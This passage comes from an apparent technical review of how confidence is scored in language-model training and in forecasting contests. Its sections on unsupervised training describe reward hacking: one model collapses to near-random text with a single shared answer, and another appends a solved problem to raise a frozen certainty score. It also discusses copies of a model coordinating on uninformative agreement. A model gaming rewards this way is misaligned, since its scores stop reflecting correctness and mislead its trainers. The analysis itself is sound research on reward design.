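f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and
g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

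Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Equal weights give c and c + ln(1 − c), the scheme that did poorly on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is such a weighted quiz plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong ones, with the first at least as large as the second. These schemes can't be hacked because, at each threshold, an honest model's expected score is the larger of (p − t)/(1 − t) and 0, which never falls as p rises.

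Lee and Lee's comparison fits this theory. It included a method based on Kalai and colleagues' quiz, in which the model states its confidence throughout its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on the mathematics benchmarks with both that method and RLCR, with calibration errors of 0.23 and 0.22 respectively.

A designer may want a model to give up when its chance p of being right is low, for example because a wrong guess would spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues show how to adjust a non-hackable scheme for this by choosing a level s and subtracting f(s) from the reward for a right answer and g(s) from the reward for a wrong one, though s is not the chance at which the model starts answering. Under RLCR with this adjustment, an honest answer has an expected reward of (p − s)² and a wrong answer with zero confidence gets s², so the model does better by trying to answer only when p is above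 2s. To make the model give up below 50%, the designer has to set s to 0.25, which makes the reward equivalent to correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, up to scale and a constant.

Training a model to follow an announced threshold has proved difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training a model with t drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each question and the scoring rule stated in the prompt. After training, the model declined to answer and made errors at about the same rates whatever threshold the prompt gave. Large penalties may have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 but 99 points at t = 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses a different training method for the same task. It justifies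 the task by arguing that a stated confidence, as in RLCR, still needs an outside rule to turn it into a decision.

Other methods adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a right answer gets 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, so answering has the higher expected reward when the model's probability p of being right is above r. The value of r is based on how often an earlier version of the model got that question right, minus a penalty that changes during training. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead samples answers to each question from the current model and rewards abstaining more when more of them are wrong.

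The second design gives the model some control over its own grading, because its wrong answers raise the reward for abstaining. Training that compares replies within a group doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting this, because a wrong answer that raises the reward of the abstaining replies in its group also raises the average it is compared against. A developer who selected models by average reward wouldn't have this protection.

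Abstention can also bring training to a halt. If every reply in a group abstains, all of them earn the same reward and none becomes more or less likely, so training can't move the model back to answering. This happens under *CalibraRL*'s default settings and under Kalai and colleagues' quiz. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines this kind of collapse and a repair for it. A model that has learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence stays stuck even if the trainer switches to RLCR, because eight identical replies all earn 0.

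## Experiments in which no outside outcome is used

A trainer who has no answer key can ask a model the same question many times and use its most common answer as the correct label for training. Other trainers use no label and reward the model for being confident. The models in these experiments gave answers without stating probabilities, so "confidence" here means how often a model repeats an answer, or how strongly it favours a few possible next tokens.

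### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained each model on the unlabelled questions of the same benchmark they used to test it. The model wrote 64 replies to each question, and the most common final answer became the label. They kept 32 of the replies and gave each a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 otherwise.

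With standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where its learning curve was close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports gains that depend on what the model can already do. Thirty steps of the same training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on the logic puzzles in SynLogic.

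Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and on larger datasets, then tested it on competition problems it had not seen. With each of three training datasets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. Trained on two of them, it matched a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 harder problems named DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final accuracy, then collapsed.

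The model's reward rose sharply during the collapse because it had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which guarantees perfect agreement. Training on the easier MATH dataset also collapsed after more than two passes through the data. The flaw in standard GRPO cannot explain the collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their spread.

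Training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 alone did not cause a collapse. For nearly every question, the model came to give the same answer on every attempt, so all its attempts earned the same reward and it stopped learning. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a small dataset lets the model settle on an answer to each question separately, while a constant supply of new questions favours a shortcut that works on all of them.

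### Rewarding certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a reward called self-certainty. At each token of a reply, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. With V possible tokens and probabilities pⱼ, the measure is

−(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V pⱼ),

and the reward is its average over the reply. With three possible tokens, it is 0 for equal probabilities, 0.07 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.93 for (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right.

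They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The last two columns of the table are programming benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
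| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results than training on correct answers in mathematics, but better results in programming. It made the model more certain of both its right and wrong answers, but the model's certainty still separated the two, and did so better than after training on correct answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, got a less encouraging result from the same 7,500 problems. They tested self-certainty and two rewards for low entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. For most models, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. They broke down Qwen2.5-3B's replies to MATH-500 as follows:

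| Training step | Right answers | Right answers in the required format | Replies in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The paper gives 235 as the number of right answers at step 40, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the two totals seem to be swapped. The decline is real but about half as large as it appears from the text.

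It isn't clear why Zhao and colleagues saw no such decline. They checked stability past step 100, but with batches a quarter of the usual size, so their first 100 steps covered only as many replies as 25 normal ones. The broadest comparison, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), supports Zhang and colleagues. It tested rewards based on agreement and on certainty, and accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. The methods differed only in when accuracy fell, which depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness.

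### How the results compare with the predicted drift to certainty

When the label comes from the forecaster's own report, theory predicts that reports will drift toward certainty, because the honest expected score G is highest at certainty. These rewards fit that prediction closely. Suppose a model gives three different answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward for each reply is the probability that another reply agrees with it. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Only the first answer gets more than that, so training makes it more common and the other two rarer.

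The average reward here is Σpᵢ², which is the Brier rule's G plus one. One of the entropy rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested rewards each reply with the logarithm of its probability, divided by its length. Without the division, the average reward is Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, the logarithmic rule's G. In both cases, training moves the model toward higher values of the convex function G, and no outcome constrains it.

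*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates what is needed to prevent this collapse. It models training on a single question under the agreement reward, with an added term that pulls the answers towards equal probabilities. With ten possible answers and a term strength below 0.1, the model almost always converges on the answer that was most common at the start. Above about 0.28, the answers always spread out evenly. In between, the result depends on the starting point. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires a strength of 0.18. If it starts at 30%, the required strength is 0.23, so a weaker term is enough when it is added early. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes replies more varied, changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does.

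For majority-vote training, they studied a bonus for rare answers. In a group of G replies, the bonus needs a weight above 1/ln(G − 1), which is 0.24 for 64 replies. The weight must be two to three times larger if the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO divides by the spread rather than before. They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Adding the bonus before the division prevented the collapse, and more questions had at least one right answer among 32 replies. But a single reply was right less often than under training without the bonus.

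A bonus like this can keep the right answer among the replies, where an outside checker might find it, but it cannot identify that answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that any exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons for a wrong label. The most common answer in a small sample may differ by chance from the answer the model gives most often overall, and more samples will fix that. If the model's usual answer is wrong, detecting or correcting the error generally requires outside supervision.

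This single-question theory predicts that the model will become certain of whichever answer it initially rated most likely on each question. The collapse on DAPO went further, because Shafayat and colleagues' model abandoned those answers and gave the same one to every question. A neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so it can learn a shortcut that a separate model for each question could not.

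### Where the early gains come from

Sharpening alone can raise accuracy. Training can increase the right answer's share of replies from 40% to 100% if it is the most common answer, but can reduce it to zero if it is not. A model therefore improves as long as its most common answers are right more often than its average reply. Its accuracy can rise no higher than that of its initial majority vote.

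Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded that ceiling. On problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote, so something the model learned on one question must have helped with others.

They call their explanation a "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer correctly earns 0 if it differs from the label, even when the label is also wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label. If every question counts equally, these figures imply that about 87% of rewards were correct even on questions with a wrong label.

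That percentage overstates how much the model can learn from such questions. Suppose 5 of 32 replies share a wrong answer, 3 are right and 24 give various other wrong answers. If the shared wrong answer becomes the label, 24 of the 32 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the 5 replies that match the label. The Lucky Hit reduces the harm from a wrong label, but can't by itself teach the right answer. The improvement has to come from questions with correct labels, or from habits that help on every question.

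Format is one such habit. Between steps 0 and 20 in Zhang and colleagues' table, the number of right answers barely changed, but the number in the required format rose from 260 to 288. With a grader that accepts only the required format, that would look like better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest a similar effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 36.3% of the middle group, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its replies to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those questions, its replies averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%. Much of the gain probably came from giving a readable answer before reaching the token limit.

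Zhang and colleagues also found that the gains depended on how uncertain the model was initially. They mixed the weights of a base model with those of a version trained to follow instructions. Mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or less improved little or not at all. This fits the idea that certainty rewards mainly remove hesitation. The rewards also reduced the use of words such as "but" and "wait", which models use when rechecking their reasoning, and this may be why accuracy later fell.

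### Freezing the label, and letting the model judge its answers

The simplest protection is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the DAPO questions were enough to identify a stopping point close to the best one on every test set. Training only on the third of the questions with the strongest initial agreement delayed the collapse and required no correct answers.

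They also tried having the untrained model vote once on every question and using those votes as fixed labels throughout training. Training became stable, and accuracy was about as high as with votes that were updated as the model changed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise attributes collapse to rewards that come from the current model, and reduces it by separating the rewards from that model.

Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they used a frozen copy of the untrained model to measure certainty, the model learned within about 100 steps to raise its reward by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. When they used the current model instead, training stayed stable. The two results are compatible because freezing a label fixes the outcome, which helps, while freezing a flawed scorer helps much less. With a frozen label, a reply earns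 the reward only by giving one particular answer. A frozen scorer gives some reward to any text, so the model can search for text that scores too high.

Training on majority-vote labels can still make a model about as accurate as training on correct answers. *TTPO* (2026) trains models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on such labels, with an objective that treats replies that match the vote differently from those that don't. On three mathematics competitions, the models averaged 40.1%, 58.6% and 62.6%, against 39.7%, 58.4% and 61.7% for a method that learns from correct answers. These results don't make the labels suitable for scoring probabilities, because a proper score against a frozen vote rewards the model for predicting how the old model voted. If the old model was wrong, the new one gets its best score by reporting confidence in the same wrong answer.

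A model can also check its answers instead of counting them. This could work where checking is easier than solving, as with substituting a proposed solution back into an equation. He et al. found that rewards from self-verification gave sustained improvement without the usual collapse, though they call their evidence for this type of reward preliminary.

A biased judge distorts stated confidence even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% chance of approval, so the model scores best on average by stating 70%. If the reward also includes a bonus for approved answers, it favours wrong answers that look convincing. If training also updates the judge, the model can get the highest possible score by approving everything and always stating 100%.

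### Scoring a forecast against a better-informed one

Another substitute for the outcome is someone else's forecast. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market for questions that nobody can settle, such as what effect a policy had. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has a private piece of evidence, sees all earlier reports and gives one probability.

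The payment replaces the outcome with the probability r given by a later reference forecaster. If the previous report was q₀ and the new one is q, the new forecaster receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the logarithmic score averaged over the reference's probabilities, minus the same score for the previous report. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy payment. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.167 if the reference's probability, r, is later 0.8. As long as the report doesn't affect r, the forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its expected value of r.

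Honesty is therefore optimal only if the forecaster expects the reference's probability to equal its own on average. That is true when the reference starts from the forecaster's honest probability and updates it on new evidence, because a forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower its probability on average.

A forecaster can raise its score by misleading the reference. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 0.5, and the first forecaster's evidence can justify only 0.49 or 0.99. The next forecaster has almost no evidence and serves as the reference. If the first forecaster believes 0.49 and reports it, the reference stays near 0.49, and the plain cross-entropy score is about −0.693. If it reports 0.99 instead, the reference believes it and also reports about 0.99, which raises the score to about −0.055.

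The remedy is to give the reference enough evidence of its own to override the lie. Suppose it also has several independent clues, each correct 70% of the time. With eight clues, lying has an expected score of about −0.63, which is still better than honesty's. With nine, lying scores about −0.74 and honesty is better. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster's influence on the reference shrinks exponentially with the number of clues. Because the possible reports are distinct, no lie improves the expected score once the number of clues exceeds some finite k.

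The market supplies those clues by using the final forecaster as the reference for everyone who reported at least k places earlier. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so forecasters don't know when they report whether they will be among the last k. Those last k have no reference far enough after them and get a flat fee instead. For k = 9 and about 50 scored forecasters, the chance of closing after each report would be 1 in 59, and any forecaster would have a 14% chance of getting the flat fee.

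The proof that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest, rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and care only about their expected payment, and all of them know this.
- They start from the same prior beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, so others can work out the evidence from a report.
- Once the true answer is given, each forecaster's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
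- Every forecaster's evidence has at least some minimum value, and no possible piece of evidence is extremely rare.

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. In another, everyone reports the same number regardless of their evidence, and all scored forecasters except the first earn zero. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", which earns as much as honesty. If each forecaster were scored against the person a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited payments. Scoring everyone against one final reference prevents this.

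### Reciprocal scoring and peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another capable group. If that group cannot see a forecaster's report, the forecaster cannot mislead it but still has a reason to hedge. Suppose a private clue has moved a forecaster from 0.5 to 0.7, and the other group is one person with an independent clue of the same quality. That person's forecast will be 0.53 on average, so the forecaster's best report is 0.53. If the group has ten such clues, its expected forecast is 0.65. Srinivasan and colleagues also find that when two separate markets score each other, honest reporting requires a well-informed reference.

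Both methods belong to peer prediction, a field that tries to elicit honest reports by comparing them with one another. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence, including the 2021 work on reciprocal scoring, as limited and mixed. Results have depended on details such as how much effort participants made and whether they could do well by all giving the same report. The market that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed had not been tested experimentally when they published it.

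The simplest peer-prediction method pays people when their answers match. Majority-vote training applies this method to language models, treating samples from one model as the peers. The collapse on DAPO is therefore an experimental example of an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same uninformative report.

Peer prediction also offers a partial remedy for that collapse. Many methods reduce the reward for uninformative agreement by comparing reports across many questions. For example, a trainer could reward agreement on the same question and subtract agreement between answers to different questions. A model that gives one answer to everything then earns 1 − 1 = 0. But copies of a model can agree by following any shared rule that turns questions into answers, so a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question, and repeats it every time, still earns the full reward.

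### When the reference is a copy of the same model

Copies meet some of the market's assumptions better than people do. They start from the same prior, and the trainer can make expected reward their only objective. But the independence assumption fails because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Sampling 1,000 replies instead of 10 gives a better estimate of the model's usual answer but adds no outside evidence. A reference given 1,000 copies' reports may therefore be no better informed than one given a single report.

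When a copy of the model serves as the reference, the best report depends on how the trainer uses that copy. If the copy is frozen and sees the same question but not the new report, the best report is the copy's average probability. For example, if the frozen copy assigns 0.9 to events that happen 70% of the time, training moves the new model toward reporting 0.9.

Suppose instead that the copies train together, and each one's stated probability is scored by cross-entropy against another's. If all of them say about 0.7 and training credits each report only with its own score, 0.7 is the best report, and training doesn't push them towards certainty. Rewarding matching answers, by contrast, sharpens the model even when each reply gets credit only for itself. But 0.3 or 0.9 would be just as stable, so the probability the copies settle on depends on where they started, not on what is true. The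 experiments above trained answers rather than stated probabilities, so they don't test this calculation.

The result changes if training rewards the copies for their combined score, because raising one report then also makes it easier for the others to predict. At 0.7, a small increase raises the combined score at a rate of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so the copies drift towards certainty. The self-resolving market has the same weakness. Its payments to successive forecasters add up to the score of the last scored report minus that of the starting one. If the market starts at 0.5 and ends at an honest 0.7, the total is about 0.08. If every copy instead reports certainty in the same answer, the total is 0.69. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that uninformative agreement pays only the first forecaster, but this does not deter the copies, because the first forecaster's gain counts for the whole team.

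Srinivasan and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that human forecasters would all swap "yes" and "no". Copies of one model could do so without communicating, since a single change to their shared parameters would change every report. The swap scores no higher than honest reporting, so training would neither encourage it nor correct it.

A trainer can make a copy more useful by giving it evidence the forecaster lacks. For a question about a November election, a copy that has read the news up to October could serve as the reference for forecasts made in June. If the October forecasts are honest and calibrated, the best June report is the true probability given the June evidence, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for the election. Freezing the October copy and hiding the June report from it would prevent coordination and manipulation, but it would not remove errors the two share.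 If the October copy says 0.9 whenever its evidence supports 0.8, the June model learns to predict the exaggerated number, and only election results could reveal the mistake.

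## What forecasting tournaments and prediction markets show

Most forecasting tournaments use a proper scoring rule to grade forecasts against real events. They then usually reward only the top scorers, so reporting honest probabilities is no longer guaranteed to maximize an entrant's expected reward.

### A prize for the best score

Suppose two people forecast one event, both believe it has a 0.7 chance, and the better score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie and a coin toss decides, so each wins half the time. If one of them reports 0.71 instead, that person scores better whenever the event happens, and so wins with probability 0.7. Their expected halved Brier score worsens by 0.0001, but this doesn't reduce their chance of winning, because only the ranking matters. The same problem arises under every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions, because the higher report always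 scores better if the event happens.

The rival has the same reason to report 0.72, and the two keep raising their reports until both reach 1. Each then wins half the time again, and the organiser has learned only that both thought "yes" more likely. A forecaster who alone returns to the honest report of 0.7 does worse, winning only if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 0.3.

The temptation to misreport can be stronger when forecasters disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance and the other believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 0.2 chance. By the same forecaster's estimate, reporting anything above 0.9 raises the chance of winning to 0.8. *Efficient Competitions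 and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true chance of 0.5, for which Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie does if it doesn't.

Real entrants usually care about their score as well as their rank, and they don't know what their rivals will report. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model forecasters with both motives in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. They find that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, and show how a decision maker can revise a probability after receiving such reports.

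A simple case illustrates the size of the exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7, and the rival's report is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A report of q beats the rival with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, so the chance of winning is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is the linear score, which is improper. If the forecaster receives the halved Brier score plus a bonus of b for winning, the best report is 0.7 + 0.2b, up to a maximum of 1. The best report is therefore 0.8 with a bonus of 0.5 and 0.9 with a bonus of 1. A decision maker who knows b can work back from either number to 0.7. With a bonus of 1.5 or more, the forecaster reports 1, and nobody can recover the belief from the report.

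Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite 2013 work by Lichtendahl and others, in which the simple average of competitors' exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of their honest ones. A simple average tends to be too cautious when forecasters hold different evidence, so exaggeration can correct it. But better methods of combining forecasts make that correction themselves and can take advantage of honest reports.

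### Luck in large tournaments

Even if nobody exaggerates, the best forecaster may have little chance of winning. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants forecast 100 questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. That amount ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst.

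In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. A contestant with errors of 0.10 beat one with errors of 0.15 in 78% of simulations. However, the winner of the tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The explanation is simplest when every event has a true chance of 0.5. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and gets a total halved Brier penalty of exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected penalty of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Among 20 such contestants, there is about a 96% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts, so together they have about the same chance of winning as a single entrant, while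 each less accurate contestant has a separate chance of getting lucky.

The paradox depends on having some near-perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 0.1, the more accurate a contestant was, the more likely they were to win, though the advantage was smaller than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. In practice they read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a lucky outlier is less likely. Aldous also quotes evidence of lasting skill, a 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues that "superforecasters", picked for their results in one year's tournament, stayed highly accurate over hundreds of later questions.

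More questions reduce the role of luck, but slowly. MacKay (2025) calculates in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster who is always off by 0.1 on even-odds events has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, with an average score 0.002 ahead of the runner-up. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner would need a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

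Luck also gives skilled entrants a reason to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments, each with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants of four types. Five skilled forecasters took their answer closest to 50% and moved it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, even less often than the unskilled entrants.

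### What competitors and professionals have done

These calculations show an incentive to misreport. To measure actual misreporting, a researcher needs to know what the forecasters believed, but tournament records contain only what they reported. The clearest evidence therefore comes from forecasters who describe what they did.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to forecast the US college basketball tournament. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, Landgraf described modelling both the games and what rivals were likely to submit, then searching for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were. This search determined how far to exaggerate the forecasts, so Landgraf didn't have to judge that by feel. The interview shows that one winner deliberately optimised for the prize, but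 not how many other entrants did so or whether Landgraf would have lost by reporting honestly.

In the York tournament, MacKay knew both the calculated and the submitted probabilities. MacKay was leading with a few matches left and switched to submitting much more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been submitting all along. If two entrants submit the same forecasts, the gap between them can't change, so copying the runner-up protects a lead. An entrant who is behind has to submit different forecasts to catch up, usually bolder ones. Competition can therefore push reports towards caution or towards 0 or 1, depending on the standings.

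The department later switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score. Near the end of the competition, some entrants then put all their probability on one result and finished with a score of minus infinity. The infinite penalty didn't deter them, since an entrant who is going to miss the prize anyway loses nothing more by finishing last. MacKay's remedy is to collect all forecasts in advance. That stops entrants from reacting to the standings, but they can still gamble from the start, as in the example with 0.71.

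Professional forecasters can have other reasons to misreport. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites a 2008 study by Bickel and Kim of the "wet bias" in weather forecasts for the public. Forecasters deliberately overstate low chances of rain, for example by reporting 25% when the chance is 5%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. Researchers can detect this bias without an admission because it rains far less often than the forecasts imply. A better scoring rule wouldn't remove the bias, because the audience's reaction causes it.

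### Contests that reward honest reports

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without randomness. With one event and a rival who reports 0.7, for example, reports of 0.71 and 0.99 both win if the event happens and lose if it doesn't. Adding events adds possible outcomes, but their number stays finite while the number of possible reports is infinite, so for some beliefs a dishonest report must do just as well as an honest one.

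The way out is to draw the winner by lottery and give better scores better odds. The odds have to sum to one. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would achieve that, but the total depends on the outcome, so the division would bring back outcome-dependent weights. Subtraction avoids this. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster relative to the average payment of the others, much as Hudson does with competing AI forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues turn the idea into a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, entrant i wins with probability

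1/n + (1/n)(score of i − average score of the others).

Adding 1 to the halved Brier score gives a suitable score. In the opening example, a forecaster who moves from 0.7 to 0.71 now lowers their chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.49995. Alice, who could not win before, wins 39% of the time, and Bob and Charlie win 31% each. If she exaggerated to 0.9 as Bob does, her chance would fall to 33%. The incentive is exact because the forecasters' chances of winning always sum to one, unlike with Sempere and Lawsen's lottery tickets.

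One drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. The formula never gives any entrant more than a 2/n chance of winning, which is 2% in a contest with 100 entrants. Averaging each entrant's chance over many events doesn't raise this limit. ELF also needs a bounded score, which rules out the logarithmic rule. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible contest can consistently favour the entrants who do better on an unbounded score.

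The second method runs a separate lottery for each event, awards the winner one point and gives the prize to the entrant with the most points. As events accumulate, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. Honesty is optimal only if forecasters regard the events as independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change their beliefs about another. Match results in a league or state results in an election often wouldn't meet this condition.

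Frongillo and colleagues show that with n entrants, the number of events this takes grows in proportion to n log n, because each event awards only one point and every entrant has a chance of getting it. Even a perfect forecaster among hopeless ones gets each point with probability 2/n, against slightly less than 1/n for each of the others, so when there are too few events, someone else in a large field is likely to match or beat the best forecaster by luck.

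They then propose a method that needs far fewer events when there are many entrants. It adds up each entrant's scores over all events and picks the winner at random, with probability proportional to exp(η × total score). This is the multiplicative weights algorithm from machine learning. When η is small, an entrant's chance of winning is almost linear in any one score, which nearly preserves the proper rule's incentive for honest reporting. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is a worse choice than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

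The table applies their formulas to a modest goal, a 95% chance of picking someone whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. Being off by 32 percentage points on every question gives a mean squared error of about 0.1.

| How the contest picks the winner | Best reports | Events that suffice, 100 entrants | Events that suffice, 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Often dishonest, but the count assumes honesty | 1,500 | 2,000 |
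| One lottery per event | Honest | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 of honest | 166,000 | 212,000 |

The proofs give a guarantee for these numbers of events, though fewer may be enough in practice. Real contests are much smaller. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and 2,278 events in the Kaggle contest that Landgraf won, but 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games. With one lottery per game, a perfect forecaster would expect at most 0.3 points. Under multiplicative weights with the setting used in the table, an entrant with a mean squared error 0.1 lower than a rival's would be only about 2% more likely to win than that rival. An organiser could raise η, but that would also permit larger lies.

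Frongillo and colleagues point to another drawback of methods that elicit only approximately honest forecasts. Entrants may still spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts, even when the gain is small. When they wrote, it was not known whether a method that elicits exactly honest forecasts could work with as few events as an approximate one.

Forecasters may also compete for influence instead of a prize. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study a system that combines experts' forecasts and, after each event, cuts each expert's weight according to the size of that expert's error. If the system uses squared errors, experts who want as much weight as possible report honestly. If it uses absolute errors, the update follows the linear score, so an expert who believes an event has probability 0.49 reports 0. This mattered for polling firms because the news site FiveThirtyEight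 rated them mainly by absolute error at the time. A designer who must keep absolute error as the measure of success can update the weights with the spherical rule, which restores honest reporting but gives a weaker guarantee on the system's error. In the long run, that error is at most 3.41 times the best expert's, compared with at most twice for the standard method when experts are honest.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

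Public forecasting sites run for years and score people on many questions, so a single lucky gamble matters less. Sempere and Lawsen describe several other problems on these sites. Most of their evidence concerns incentives, and they often say they don't think forecasters exploit these incentives on purpose.

On the platform CSET-Foretell, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. A "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come only in five years, when the score would no longer matter. Sempere and Lawsen treat this as a case of someone who had stopped reporting true probabilities. The forecaster cared more about the score after a "yes" than after a "no", and a person who cares nothing about the score after a "no" does best by reporting a 100% chance of "yes".

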